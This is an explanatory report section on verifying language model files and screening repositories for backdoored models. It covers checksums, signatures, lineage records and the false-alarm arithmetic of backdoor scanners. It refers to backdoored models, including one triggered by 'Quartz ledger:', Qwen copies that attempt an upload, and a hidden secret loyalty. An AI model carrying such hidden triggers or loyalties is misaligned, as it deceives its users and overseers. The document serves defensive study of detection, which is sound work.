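A buyer can also use checksums to check whether a model's files are the ones its developer released. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, 256 bits long with the common method SHA-256. Changing a single weight in the file gives a completely different checksum. If the buyer's checksum matches the developer's, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

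The match is useful only if the buyer has the right checksum. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page may be able to replace the checksum beside it too. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key approved this exact file. The signature should cover the whole package, including the software that splits text into tokens and the template that formats conversations, since changes to either can alter the model's behaviour.

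A lineage record extends this to the model's history. It lists the base model, training data and software that went into each version, with a checksum for each and a signature from whoever did the work. The signatures prove who vouched for the record, but proving that the training happened as described would require repeating it or using a cryptographic proof like the one Goldwasser and colleagues propose.

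Checksums and signatures protect a buyer from someone who tampers with a model after its release. They don't test whether the model is safe, so they don't protect against the developer or anyone who tampered with the training data earlier. If the maker of the capitals model signed the version that responds to "Quartz ledger:", the signature would be valid and the backdoor would still work. In the Qwen case, every copy could match Alibaba's original exactly and attempt the same upload.

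Lineage records become more useful once somebody finds a fault. Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. If investigators confirmed a backdoor in one release, they could use good records to identify the derivatives that started from it. The owners of those derivatives would still have to test each one, because later training might have weakened or removed the backdoor.

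An auditor can also use records to find the training data, where Lamerton and Roger found a secret loyalty much more easily than in the finished model. But a checksum doesn't show what the data contains, so the auditor also needs permission to read it.

Many legitimate copies of a model fail a simple checksum comparison. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which changes the checksum. If the supplier publishes the exact conversion procedure, the buyer can repeat it on the signed original and check that the result matches the copy. Fine-tuned copies are harder to verify this way, because repeating the training is expensive and may not give identical weights.

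### How many alarms would be false

A public repository has to screen many models whose history it cannot verify. Suppose it receives 10,000 uploads, 10 of which have backdoors, and its scanner has the 91.4 percent detection rate and 9.7 percent false-positive rate that Zeng and colleagues measured. The scanner catches about 9 of the 10 backdoored models but also flags about 970 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct.

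The proportion depends heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows:

| Backdoored models among 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 960 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 970 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 970 | 0.09% |

With 10 backdoored uploads, passing the scan still lowers a model's chance of having a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But if the repository rejected every flagged model, it would turn away almost a tenth of its honest contributors.

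A second, more careful examination could reduce the number of flagged models. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra correctly labelled 72.8 percent of edited models as tampered and wrongly labelled 1 of 103 unedited ones. If the repository had Astra examine every flagged model, and if Astra's errors were unrelated to the scanner's, about 7 backdoored models and 9 clean ones would remain, few enough for a person to investigate. Astra would need up to two hours per model, or almost 2,000 hours for the roughly 980 flagged models, and the two checks together would miss about 3 of the 10 backdoors. The assumption of unrelated errors is optimistic, since both checks could wrongly flag a clean model with strange weights.

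Microsoft's scanner seems to avoid the problem, because it flagged none of the 13 clean models in its main test. But a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 21 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13:

$$(1-0.21)^{13} \approx 0.05$$

The result is therefore compatible with anything from no false alarms in the repository to about 2,100.

If 10 in 10,000 uploaded models have backdoors, a scanner's false-positive rate must be below about 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take a test on roughly 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Testers would probably have to use public models they presume to be clean. If 1 in 1,000 of those had a backdoor, about three of the 3,000 would, and a scanner that correctly flagged them would appear to have raised three false alarms.
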